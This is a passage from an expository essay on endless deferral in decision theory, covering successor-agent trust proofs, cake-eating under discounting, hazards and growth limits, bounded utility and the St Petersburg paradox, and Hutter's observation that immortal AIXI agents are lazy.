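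### Trusting successors about less

Fallenstein's 2013 note keeps the line of agents endless and their theories sound by having each agent trust its successor about less. Theory n consists of PA and an axiom stating that if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory n + 1 is consistent. Checking one number is mechanical, so if ZFC is consistent, theory n can prove that n encodes no such proof, and therefore that theory n + 1 is consistent.

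The condition in the axiom is a base case that is never reached. If ZFC were inconsistent, some number would encode the first proof of a contradiction. The theory with that number would be no stronger than PA, and working back from it would show that all the earlier theories were consistent. ZFC can prove all this. So if theory 0 were inconsistent, ZFC could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem ZFC would then be inconsistent.

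Each theory in this series also proves that if the next one proves something will never happen, it never will. If such a claim were false, there would be a counterexample, which the next theory could verify, and it would then contradict itself. Agents can therefore pass on a goal such as never destroying the world, which is Fallenstein's example, through endlessly many successors. "Press the button within the first 1,000 days" is also a goal of this kind, because a record of those days would show whether the agents had failed. "Press the button at some time" is not, because no finite record could show that they had failed.

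Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that discount future rewards. When each period's reward is limited, discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so a finite calculation could refute a false claim that one plan is at least as good as another. An agent can therefore trust its successor's proofs of such claims.

Discounting makes the agent press the button even without a theory of trust. With β = 0.9, pressing today is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, whatever the agent believes about its successors. More generally, false beliefs about distant acts can do little harm if those acts can change utility only slightly. But not everyone has goals like this, and someone who cares about humanity's survival may deny that dying out after a million years is almost as good as lasting forever.

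### Whether infinite cases matter

Some people doubt that the paradox reveals a problem worth solving, because no real line of agents is endless and many otherwise good methods of reasoning fail in infinite problems. Others reply that a person can see at once that someone has to press the button, even in the infinite case. They argue that a theory that doesn't account for this leaves out part of how people reason, and so gives less assurance about an AI that relies on that theory.

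The defenders' argument is stronger, because the agents can fail even in a finite world if they reason as if they will always have successors. If the line unexpectedly stops at agent 1,000, each agent will have waited for the next one to press, and nobody will have done it. The doubters are right, however, that the problem disappears if the agents know where the line ends.

### Later work on trust

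Mathematicians have since found a limit on how much each agent can trust its successor. The theorem's proof relies on the claim that there is an agent whose theory has no proof of a later press. Logicians call claims of this form Σ2. Pakhomov and Walsh proved in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) that no program can list an endless series of theories that prove only true Σ2 claims, with each theory proving this about the next.

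A chain of theories can continue forever if each has to trust the next only about simpler claims. A Σ1 claim states that some finite check succeeds, and *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that a program can list an endless series of theories in which each proves no false Σ1 claims and proves that the next doesn't either. If agents used these theories and each searched for a proof for only a limited time, the button would get pressed. "Some later agent presses" would then be a Σ1 claim, so no theory in the series could prove it if it were false. If every agent found a proof of it, none would press and it would be false, so at least one agent would run out of time and press.

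Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, found that a series with a more complicated description can escape the limit on Σ2 trust. How complicated the description must be depends on how it encodes the theories. A formula that picks out each theory's axioms directly can be simpler than one that gives the code number of a program for generating them.

Other researchers have changed the logic or the model of the agent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two that avoid this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Consistent beliefs alone wouldn't get the button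 pressed, since the agents in the oracle version also have them.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximize expected utility. They build on Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to in advance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it can't predict exactly what its later selves will do.

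The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and it can't force further modifications. The agent must also value its best later choice at least as highly as that choice deserves, without knowing what the choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. This last assumption also allows the agent to overestimate its later choices, which is the error in the button problem, so an agent can satisfy it while trusting successors that never press the button.

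A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to undervalue its later choices by a limited amount. The agent can then expect to gain at most that amount by modifying itself, so it comes to fully trust its later choices only if learning reduces the error to zero.

Demski and colleagues expect that more realistic theorems will still have to restrict self-modification. An agent can't learn from experience whether an infinite chain of modifications was a good idea, because at any finite time it has not yet seen the full consequences.

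## End dates, risk of loss and limits to growth

If a line of successors has a known last date, one of them will press the button. A known last date also gives the owner of a growing cake a best plan, which the owner can find by reasoning backward from that date.

### A known last date

Suppose the last date is T, utility is linear and βR is above 1. At T the agent eats everything, since leftovers are worth nothing. One period earlier, a unit of cake is worth 1 if eaten and βR if saved, so the agent saves it. The same comparison holds at every earlier date, so the agent eats nothing until T. With R = 1.05, the cake grows to 131 times its original size after 100 periods. Discounted at β = 0.97 per period, that final meal is worth about six times as much as eating the original cake immediately.

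With an end date, the agent has a best plan, which is to consume everything on the last day. If the end date were later, the agent would wait until then to consume.

Curvature spreads the meals out, though not always by much. Take the agent with γ = 0.5, R = 1.05 and β = 0.99, which had no best plan over an infinite horizon. Its meals should grow by the factor (βR)^(1/γ), about 1.081 a period, while the cake grows by only 1.05. Each meal therefore uses up more of today's cake than the meal before it, by the factor x = (βR)^(1/γ)/R, which is about 1.029. If n periods remain, including today, and the first meal has size c, the whole series costs

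c(1 + x + x² + ... + x^(n−1)).

The agent can afford exactly the series that uses up the cake, so

share eaten today = (1 − x)/(1 − x^n).

Lujan's *Consumption Theory* (2025) gives this formula for a consumer who may also have an income. Carroll and Shanker calculate the same shares one period at a time, working backward from the last. The inverse of today's share is 1 plus x times the inverse of next period's share. The agent eats all of the remaining cake in the last period, 49% of it in the period before, and 32% in the one before that.

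The table compares this agent with the undiscounted agent with γ = 2, which had a best plan even without an end date.

| Periods left | Share eaten today, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.99 | Share eaten today, γ = 2 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8% | 11.1% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 0.009% | 2.4% |

For the agent with γ = 2, x is below 1, so distant meals take little of today's cake. The share it eats settles at 2.4%, as it did with an infinite horizon, and is almost the same whether the end is 200 or 2,000 periods away. For the other agent, distant meals take more of today's cake than near ones. With 200 periods left, it reserves 76% of the cake for the final 50. If the cake is 100 units, it eats less than a hundredth of a unit today and about 46,700 units on the last day.

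An economy can also have a last date and capital that people cannot eat. *Solution to an Open Question about Optimal Economic Growth Models* (Huong, Kaya and Yen, 2023) completes the solution of such a model with linear utility. Each unit of capital produces A units of output a year, which people either eat or invest. If A is greater than the labour force's growth rate plus the planner's discount rate, the planner invests all output until a switching date and nothing afterwards. Otherwise, people eat all the output from the start.

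The switching date depends on how long an investment takes to pay for itself. Suppose capital produces 10% of its own value each year, the labour force grows by 1% and the planner discounts at 3%. A unit of output invested today takes about 12.8 years to return one discounted unit per worker. If less time than that remains, people do better to eat the unit. So they eat only in the last 12.8 years, whether the economy lasts for 50 years or 500.

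Sometimes the end date is just the limit of what a planner tries to foresee. Groth (2017), in *Optimal capital accumulation*, observes that planners often know too little about the distant future to plan for it, and therefore lets them stop at a chosen date, provided that they leave a required amount of capital. In the 100-period cake problem with linear utility, leaving a cake of the original size for whoever comes next would reduce the final meal by less than 1%. But to decide how much to leave, the planner must judge what capital will be worth after the end date, a judgment the end date was supposed to make unnecessary.

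An agent that keeps moving its end date may gain nothing from having one. If it always plans for 100 periods, including the current one, then with linear utility it always intends to eat in the last period, so it never eats. The agent with γ = 0.5 does eat. It always plans as if it has 100 periods left, so it eats 0.18% of the cake each period.

### A constant risk of loss

An agent that doesn't know when the end will come faces a hazard, a chance in each period of losing the stock. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat all the berries first. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, the blackbird should value the ripe berries as if discounting them at a rate equal to the hazard.

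For an agent with linear utility and no discounting, waiting one period multiplies the expected meal by (1 − h)R, where h is the hazard. At R = 1.05, the agent should wait if h is below about 4.8% and eat at once if it is higher.

When utility is curved or the agent also discounts, β(1 − h) takes the place of β, and the impatience condition becomes

β(1 − h)R^(1−γ) is below 1.

The agent with γ = 0.5 and β = 0.99 therefore needs a hazard of only about 1.4% to have a best plan, compared with 3.8% if its utility were linear. At a hazard of 2% it eats 1.2% of the cake each year. (This assumes that losing the cake yields zero utility. With γ at 1 or above, eating nothing has a utility of minus infinity, so the substitution works only if the hazard is the agent's own death.)

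Forest owners face the same problem, since trees gain value as they grow but may burn. *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing* finds that an owner can add the fire hazard to the discount rate and then plan as if there were no fires. This holds only if thinning the trees doesn't change the hazard, and thinning may raise it for a while.

A hazard can also depend on how long the agent has waited, for example because a growing hoard attracts more thieves. If the hazard starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, it overtakes a 5% return after about 40 years. For an agent with linear utility, waiting is worthwhile until then but not afterwards, so there is a best date to consume.

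A constant hazard below the return doesn't prevent endless deferral. At an annual return of 5% and an annual hazard of 3%, the stock has less than a 5% chance of surviving for 100 years, but if it survives it will be 131 times as large. The expected meal is about 6.3 times the original stock, so the agent waits. The same comparison favours waiting every year, so an agent that always follows it will eventually lose the stock with probability 1.

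Risk can encourage saving rather than earlier consumption. In Carroll and Shanker's model, consumers may lose a period's income but not their savings. This gives them a reason to save more, because they would live on their savings if the income didn't arrive.

### A hazard of unknown size

The agent may not know how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose utility is linear, there is no discounting and the stock grows by 3% a year. The hazard is constant, but the agent thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The average of 5.5% is above the return, so it might seem that the agent should eat at once.

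If growth and risk both run continuously, the expected value of waiting t years, as a multiple of eating now, is

½e^(0.02t) + ½e^(−0.07t).

The first term covers the possibility that the hazard is 1%, in which case the expected meal grows by 2% a year. The second covers the possibility that it is 10%, in which case the expected meal shrinks by 7% a year. The shrinking term matters most at first, but it can never fall below zero, while the growing term can grow without limit.

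| Years | Value of planning to wait this long | Chance that the hazard is 1%, if the stock has survived | Expected hazard, if the stock has survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 71% | 3.6% |
| 14 | 0.85 | 78% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 1.00 | 95% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 1.37 | 99% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 3.69 | 99.99% | 1.0% |

Short waits lose value, but any wait longer than about 32 years is better than eating now, and no length is best. An agent that considers only the next year eats immediately, while one that compares whole plans waits and then has no date at which to stop. The short-sighted agent does better here than the one that keeps waiting, as the present-biased agent did in the bounded button puzzle.

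Each safe year also makes the agent more willing to wait, because it is evidence that the hazard is low. After 14 safe years the expected hazard has fallen to the 3% return, and from then on waiting even one more year is worthwhile.

In 1998 Peter Sozou, a researcher in behavioural ecology, used an unknown hazard to explain why animals and people seem to discount the distant future at lower rates than the near future. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the mathematics. The agent weights each possible hazard by its probability. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which allows hazards arbitrarily close to zero, the value of a reward t years away is multiplied by exactly 1/(1 + kt). Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting.

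Under hyperbolic discounting of this kind, a steadily growing stock has no best date for consumption. At a 3% return, the value of waiting t years is e^(0.03t)/(1 + kt), and the numerator eventually outgrows the denominator for any k. Even if the average hazard k is 50% a year, waiting more than about 143 years is better than eating now.

Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's theory doesn't explain people who resolve to do a task early and then put it off. If the task still hasn't gone away as the date approaches, the expected hazard falls, so they should discount the future less and become more determined to do it on time. Although this objection addresses a different question, the same mechanism traps the patient agent, because the stock looks safer the longer it survives.

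Uncertainty about timing can have the opposite effect. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, a blackbird chooses between raspberries and a richer crop of blackberries that should ripen later. Either crop may ripen early, but this becomes less likely as days pass without it happening. The blackberries then lose more of their appeal than the raspberries do, because more of their value depended on early ripening. The bird may therefore wait for the blackberries at first and later switch to the raspberries.

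Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, makes a similar argument about public projects whose effects last for centuries, such as limiting climate change. Nobody knows what interest rates will be that far ahead, and Weitzman argues that one should average the discount factors across the possible futures, not the rates. If the rate may be 1% or 10% with equal probability, a benefit 100 years away is worth about 37% of its full value at 1% and almost nothing at 10%. The average is about 18%, the same as discounting at 1.7% a year. At the average rate of 5.5%, the benefit would be worth only 0.4%.

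Weitzman proves that, as the benefit moves further away, the appropriate discount rate falls towards the lowest possible one. The formula averages the possible rates, weighting each by its probability times its discount factor. The high rates lose their weight because compounding makes distant benefits negligible in the futures where those rates apply. If the rates are hazards, the weights are the probabilities that a surviving agent would assign, as in the table above. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, report that Britain and France have adopted declining rates and consider whether the United States should too.

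A declining discount rate doesn't by itself favour waiting. In Weitzman's argument the uncertain rate reflects the return on capital, so savings also grow slowly in a future with a low discount rate. If the two rates are always equal, growth and discounting cancel in every possible future. The stock in the example, however, grows by 3% whichever hazard turns out to be correct.

The argument also depends on the hazard staying the same. Suppose instead that it is drawn at random each year, with equal chances of 1% and 10%. Surviving last year is then no evidence about this year's hazard, and each year of waiting lowers the expected value by about 2.4%, so the agent should eat at once. Weitzman allows for an intermediate case, in which low rates last a long time but not forever. The lowest rate then matters for distant centuries but may not matter for distant millennia.

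### Growth that slows down

So far the stock has grown by a constant percentage, which nothing physical can do forever. Suppose instead that a civilization expands through space in every direction at a constant speed, gathering resources that are spread evenly. After t years it has reached a sphere whose radius is proportional to t, so its resources are proportional to t³. Suppose also that consuming these resources ends the expansion. (If it could eat what it had gathered without slowing down, it would have no reason to wait.)

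With linear utility and a discount rate of ρ, a single splurge at date t is worth t³e^(−ρt) today. The stock grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a millennium. Waiting is worthwhile until this rate has fallen to ρ, so the best date is

t = 3/ρ.

The civilization should wait 300 years at a discount rate of 1% a year, and 3,000 years at 0.1%. The exact date matters little, since at 0.1% a splurge in year 2,000 is worth about 81% as much as one in year 3,000.

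Any positive constant discount rate is enough here, because the growth rate eventually falls below it, whereas under constant percentage growth the discount rate had to be high enough to outweigh the return. A constant hazard adds to the discount rate, so combining a hazard of 0.1% with a discount rate of 0.1% halves the wait to 1,500 years. Curvature in the utility function also shortens the wait. If utility is proportional to the square root of consumption (γ = 0.5), the best date is 1.5/ρ.

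If ρ is zero and there is no hazard, there is no best date to consume, because the stock is always larger a year later. Between years 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 it grows by only 0.0003%, but that is still a reason to wait. The same would be true if resources grew only with the logarithm of time.

A hazard of unknown size can still produce a best date if its lowest possible value is above zero. With even odds on hazards of 1% and 10% a year, the best time for the splurge is about 300 years away, almost exactly the same as with a known hazard of 1%. Sozou's hazards can be arbitrarily close to zero, and with them the value of waiting until time t is t³/(1 + kt). This rises forever, so there is no best date even though growth slows.

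### A stock with a ceiling

If the stock can't grow beyond some maximum, whether there is a best time to eat it depends on whether it ever reaches that maximum. Suppose the agent must eat the whole stock at once, doesn't discount, and has linear utility. A stock that starts at a tenth of its maximum and grows continuously at 5% a year reaches the maximum after about 46 years, and from then on every date is equally good. The agent has a best plan but could still wait forever out of indifference, as in the borderline cake problem. A rule to eat when dates tie prevents that, as does any risk of losing the stock, however small.

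If the stock closes 5% of the remaining gap to its ceiling each year, it never reaches the ceiling, so waiting always adds something. The agent then has no best date to consume, as in the bounded button puzzle.

Camacho, Ruan and Zou (2025), in *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction*, put a ceiling on capital in an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital. Consumption cannot exceed output, γ is between 0 and 1, and the planner discounts at a positive rate. With the ceiling, a best plan exists whenever the discount rate is below the net return on capital. Under this plan, consumption rises steadily until capital reaches its ceiling in finite time, then stays forever at the highest level the economy can sustain.

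For example, suppose the net return is 5%, γ is 0.5 and the discount rate is 1%. Without a ceiling on capital, the planner would have no best plan, because that requires a discount rate above 2.5%. Now suppose capital starts at 100 units and can't exceed 1,000. In Camacho and colleagues' solution, consumption starts at about 0.3 units a year and grows by 8% a year. After 64 years, capital reaches its ceiling and consumption reaches 50 units a year, where it stays.

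For the first 35 years, people consume less than the 5 units a year that the original 100 units could have supported from the start. With linear utility, they would consume nothing until capital reached its ceiling after 46 years. This sacrifice does end, because at the ceiling people gain nothing by investing more than it takes to replace worn-out capital.

Camacho and colleagues require a positive discount rate because total utility would otherwise be infinite. This requirement matters less here than it did for the expanding civilization. As the discount rate falls towards zero, the time to reach the ceiling in the example falls only from 64 years to 59, and initial consumption falls to about 0.13 units. At exactly zero, this limiting path is still the best by the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals. The planner can therefore stop saving without discounting, as long as there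 is some way to compare infinite totals.

The ceiling stops mattering once the planner's discount rate exceeds the net return on capital. Consumption and capital then shrink forever, and the planner invests nothing if the discount rate exceeds a second, higher threshold.

Land, natural resources and pollution could all impose such a ceiling. Camacho and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge and other intangible capital may have no clear upper bound. Their result therefore depends on intangible capital eventually needing something physical that is limited. Diminishing returns can also limit saving without a fixed ceiling, as they do in Koopmans's economy when generations count equally.

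### Which limits are enough

The table gives the best date for an agent with linear utility that must eat the whole stock at once. Unless otherwise noted, the stock grows by 5% a year.

| Limit | Best date without discounting | Best date with discounting at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | none |
| Known end in year 100 | year 100 | year 100 |
| Hazard of 3% a year | none | none |
| Hazard of 6% a year | now | now |
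| Growth proportional to t³ | none | year 3,000 |
| Ceiling reached in year 46 | any date from year 46 | year 46 |
| Ceiling approached but never reached | none | about year 77 |

A known end date, or a constant hazard of loss higher than the return, ends the deferral without discounting. A ceiling that the stock reaches does too, if the agent eats when it is indifferent between eating and waiting. If growth slows, or the stock only approaches a ceiling, ending the deferral also takes a discount rate or a hazard, but any constant rate above zero is enough. If the hazard is lower than the return, the agent must also discount by more than the difference, which is about 2% a year at 5% growth and a 3% hazard.

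A very low discount rate can still put the best date to consume absurdly late. If the payoff grows in proportion to t³ and the discount rate is one ten-thousandth of a percent a year, the best date is three million years away. An agent that waits that long is correctly following its best plan, but until then nobody could distinguish it from an agent that will never consume.

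## Satiation and bounded utility

End dates, hazards and limits to growth all restrict what an agent can get by waiting. An agent's preferences can also end deferral, if a larger stock eventually adds little or nothing to its utility. Agents behave differently depending on whether they reach satiation, a level of consumption beyond which more adds no utility, or have utility that keeps rising towards a ceiling without reaching it.

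### Reaching a ceiling and approaching one

Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit of stock, which grows by 5% each period, and must eat all of it in a single period. The table shows how long the agent should wait under four utility functions.

| Utility of eating c units | Ceiling on utility | Best wait, β = 1 | Best wait, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c up to 10 units, then constant | reached | any wait of 48 periods or more | 47 periods |
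| c/(1 + c) | approached, never reached | none | 28 periods |
| logarithm of 1 + c | none | none | about 99 periods |
| c | none | none | none |

The stock passes 10 units after 48 periods. From then on, an undiscounting agent that is satiated at 10 units is indifferent between eating and waiting, as it was when the stock itself reached a ceiling. It again needs some small penalty for delay to give it a reason to eat. If there is a one-in-a-million chance per period of losing the stock, the agent does best by waiting exactly 48 periods.

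With utility c/(1 + c), the agent gets 0.5 if it eats immediately. After 28 periods the stock is 3.9 units, with a utility of 0.80, or 0.60 after discounting at β = 0.99. Later meals are larger, but their utility rises too slowly to make up for the discounting. Without discounting, utility is 0.992 after 100 periods and 0.99994 after 200, and because it never stops rising, the agent has no best date to eat, like the agent at the bounded button.

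A utility ceiling that is approached but never reached doesn't end deferral by itself, but adding any constant discount rate above zero does, however fast the stock grows. The best wait is also fairly short, at 79 periods for β = 0.999 and 127 for β = 0.9999. Each tenfold cut in the discount rate adds only about 47 periods, whereas it multiplied the expanding civilization's wait by ten.

Logarithmic utility is unbounded, but an agent who has it and discounts the future still has a best date to consume. At 5% growth, each further period of waiting eventually adds about the same amount of utility. That amount is a shrinking proportion of the total, so at some point it no longer makes up for the discounting.

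### More than one meal

An agent that can eat in every period has a stronger reason to start, because it can never recover a missed meal. Suppose it doesn't discount and is satiated at 10 units per period. With 210 units it can eat 10, let the remaining 200 grow back to 210, and repeat this forever. Starting from 1 unit, it takes about 110 periods to save that much. If we rank plans by their total shortfall from satiation, as Ramsey did with bliss, the best plan is to save until it has 210 units and then eat 10 every period. If it waits longer, it loses 10 units of utility with each skipped meal and makes no later meal more valuable.

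The agent with utility c/(1 + c) had no best date for a single meal, but it too has a best plan if it can eat repeatedly, even without discounting. It eats nothing for about 62 periods, then eats meals that start tiny and grow forever. The gap between a meal's utility and the ceiling shrinks by about 2.4% with each meal, so the gaps have a finite sum.

### When the number of beneficiaries can grow

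Capping each person's utility didn't help Shiell's society, because its population kept growing. An agent that can create its own beneficiaries has the same problem.

Suppose creating a person uses 1 unit of stock, and a person who consumes x units has a utility of x/(1 + x), which is always below 1. An agent with a stock of S units maximizes total utility by creating S/2 people and giving each 1 unit to consume. Each person then has a utility of 0.5, for a total of S/4. Total utility is therefore proportional to the stock, even though each person's utility is bounded. With R = 1.05 and β = 0.99, an agent feeding one existing person should wait 28 periods, but an agent that can create people has no best date to consume.

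Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, puts no limit on the value of creating good lives. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, add that giving priority to the badly off or also valuing equality doesn't automatically create one.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill, proposes a theory of population value with an upper bound. It considers a future civilization that could copy digital minds without limit. Almost all existing theories imply that the best use of fixed resources would be endless replicas of whichever mind produces the most well-being per unit of resources. MacAskill finds such a future impoverished and argues that variety is valuable in itself.

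The proposal arranges all possible types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds to the "intensity" at its own location and nearby, in proportion to how good it is. The value at each location rises with intensity, but more and more slowly, and never exceeds a fixed limit. The value of the world is the sum of these values across the landscape, with bad experiences counted separately and negatively. Each additional copy of the same experience therefore adds less than the one before.

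Without discounting, an agent with these values would still have no best date for a single splurge, because waiting longer would always bring it closer to the limit. The limit may also be far away. According to MacAskill's replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, a second copy of an experience adds almost as much value as the first, so value is nearly proportional to resources until there are very many copies.

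Under steady percentage growth, though, even a distant ceiling on utility takes effect fairly soon. If utility is c/(K + c), an agent must consume K units to get halfway to the ceiling. Raising K from 1 to a trillion lengthens the best wait at β = 0.99 from 28 periods to about 594.

### Gambles and the case for a ceiling

The main argument for bounded utility comes from the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins a prize that doubles with every toss. The game's expected value is infinite, like that of the coin-tossing rule for the unbounded button, yet few people would pay much to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the game to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713.

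In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested two solutions, which correspond to different rows of the table above. The first was satiation, meaning that a sensible person gets no more satisfaction from 20 million coins than from 10 million. The second was that the value of money rises with the square root of the amount, and so has no upper limit. On the second assumption, Cramér's version of the game, with a first prize of one coin, is worth about 2.9 coins.

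Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the second solution fails if the prizes are larger. If the prize quadruples with each toss, its square root doubles, and the expected utility is infinite again. Only a ceiling on utility prevents this for every possible series of prizes. The same is true of deferral. The agent with logarithmic utility had a best date because the stock grew by only 5% a period. If the stock grew so fast that its logarithm rose by 5% a period, there would be no best date at β = 0.99. With a ceiling, discounting gives a best date at any rate of growth.

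*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) calls Menger's argument flawed and objects that utility doesn't need a limit if wealth has one. A limit on wealth can end deferral even if utility has no limit. But the prize doesn't have to be money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests days in Heaven, and nobody has shown that these must become less valuable as they accumulate.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a series of gambles that resembles repeated waiting. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years at 0.999 times that probability, and so on. Every exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them your ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and you die that night.

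Each exchange is like waiting one period with a tenfold return and a 0.1% hazard. If value is proportional to the number of years, and therefore unbounded, you should always accept another exchange. If L years are worth L/(L + 100), you should stop after five exchanges, with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it implies that any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. For someone who maximizes expected value, being reckless is the same as having no ceiling on utility. They show that reckless theories also conflict with the simple principle that a gamble can't be better than all of its possible outcomes. The coin-tossing rule at the unbounded button violates this principle.

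The standard axioms of expected utility theory also require bounded utility, as Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. One of them, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is worse than B. Suppose A is a St Petersburg game with infinite expected utility, B is two dollars, and C is one dollar. Even a minute chance of A then makes the mixture better than B, so the axiom fails. Applying continuity to games with infinitely many possible prizes therefore rules out unbounded utility.

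Another option is to keep unbounded utility and measure infinite expectations more finely. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth half as much as playing it for certain. Finer measurement could help an agent rank its coin-tossing rules, but there would still be no best rule.

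### What a ceiling costs

Arntzenius and colleagues reject bounded utility as a general requirement and call such restrictions a "craven line of retreat". Their counterexample is Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. If the chance is one in a million, those years must be worth more than a million times as much as the dollar, and if it is one in a trillion, more than a trillion times as much. His utility therefore has no upper bound, yet nothing about his preferences seems incoherent.

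Methuselah's case makes it hard to call unbounded utility irrational, but his choices could never prove that his utility is unbounded, because a bounded utility function with a high enough bound would fit any finite number of them. His case therefore gives no reason to doubt that actual people have bounded utility.

Arntzenius and colleagues also argue that a ceiling on utility wouldn't remove the oddities of infinite cases. Imagine infinitely many friends in a line numbered from 0. Friend 1 gives $1 to friend 0, friend 2 gives $2 to friend 1, and so on. Everyone ends up a dollar richer, even if everyone's utility is bounded. Satan's apple supports their point, since Eve's utility has a ceiling and she is still ruined.

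Writers on population ethics object that a ceiling on utility leads to wrong conclusions about other people's lives. Kosonen notes that if the value of extra happy lives is close to its limit, saving some very large number of people for certain is better than saving any larger number with a probability just below 1. A coin toss that might create vastly more happy lives could even be worse than not tossing, because it might also give one more person a headache. Similarly, if there is a limit to how bad things can get, a chance of giving one more person a lollipop could outweigh an equal chance of a great many more lives of suffering.

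A ceiling on the value of total well-being can also favour options that are worse for everyone. Suppose a coin toss determines the well-being of two people. Under the first policy, both get 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Under the second, one gets 9.8 and the other gets nothing, depending on the toss. Each person expects 5 under the first policy and 4.9 under the second. But if the value of a total T is T/(1 + T), the first policy has an expected value of 0.48 and the second 0.91. Kosonen shows more generally that combining total utilitarianism with bounded utility sometimes recommends prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some.

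Beckstead and Thomas object that if value has a ceiling, the importance of helping people in poverty today could depend on how much good happened long ago in distant galaxies. The best time to consume could depend on this too. Suppose an agent values the whole universe at V/(1 + V), where V is all the good it contains, and faces a 1% hazard each period instead of discounting. The agent should wait 28 periods if nothing else of value exists, but 75 if distant galaxies already contain 9 units of good. The extra good puts the agent on a flatter part of its utility curve, where the value of its own contribution stays nearly proportional to its size for longer.

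These objections are much stronger against a ceiling on the value of all lives than against a ceiling on what one agent gets from its own consumption. It is easy to accept that each extra meal matters less to someone who has already eaten, but hard to accept that each extra person's suffering matters less because many others are suffering too.

### One goal without a limit

An agent may be easily satisfied in most respects but have one goal that it can always pursue further. Even if that goal has very little weight, it can eventually determine when the agent consumes.

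The agent that is satiated at 10 units and discounts at β = 0.99 should eat after 47 periods. Suppose it also gets 0.001 units of utility from each unit of stock it spends on building monuments, compared with 1 from each unit it eats, up to 10. If it must spend the whole stock at once, period 47 is still better than the periods just before and after it. But spending the stock after 221 periods is better still, and each further period of waiting adds more utility, so the agent has no best date. With a weight of only one millionth on monuments, the same thing happens from about 403 periods.

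Being able to eat in portions doesn't remove the agent's reason to defer. A unit spent on food today yields 1 unit of utility. The same unit saved for monuments yields more than 1 unit of discounted utility after 179 periods, and this amount grows without limit as the agent waits longer. So the agent has reason to postpone even meals that would easily satisfy it.

This happens because the agent adds the two utilities. If it instead capped their sum, discounting would again give it a best date. It could also bind itself to reserve part of the stock for food, which would protect its meals but would not get any monuments built.

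Uncertainty about values can have the same effect. Suppose an agent is 99.9% confident that consumption beyond 10 units is worthless and gives a 0.1% probability to the view that every unit is worth as much as the first. If the agent weights each view by its probability, it has exactly the same expected utility as the monument builder. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that an agent that weights theories this way must be reckless if it has any confidence in a reckless theory.

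*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that gives an ethical theory only 1% credence but follows it because the theory assigns such high stakes to the choice. The paper finds that trimming, in which the robot disregards extreme evaluations that have low credence, partly avoids the problem. Trimming could stop the uncertain agent from deferring by letting it disregard the unlikely view, but it would not stop the monument builder, who has no uncertainty and wants more monuments.

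## What patience in AI agents implies

People mostly don't choose how patient they are, but the designer of an AI agent has to choose how far ahead it looks and what it counts as reward. Researchers trying to define an ideal agent ran into endless deferral when they made these choices.

### Immortal agents

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent called AIXI, which could in principle learn to act well in a very wide range of environments. It considers every program that might be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in this definition.

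Letting the horizon grow without limit would remove the arbitrary choice, but Hutter shows how this can go wrong in a passage headed "Immortal agents are lazy". In the example, an agent that works for n days in a row may then take n² days of holiday. A day of holiday is worth 1 and a day of work is worth 0. An agent that will live for 110 days does best by working for 10 and resting for 100, while one that will live for 10,100 days should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The best time to start the holiday gets later as the life gets longer, and an agent that takes this pattern to its limit works forever and gets nothing. As in Shiell's growing economy, each finite life has a good plan, but these plans approach the worst one as the life gets longer.

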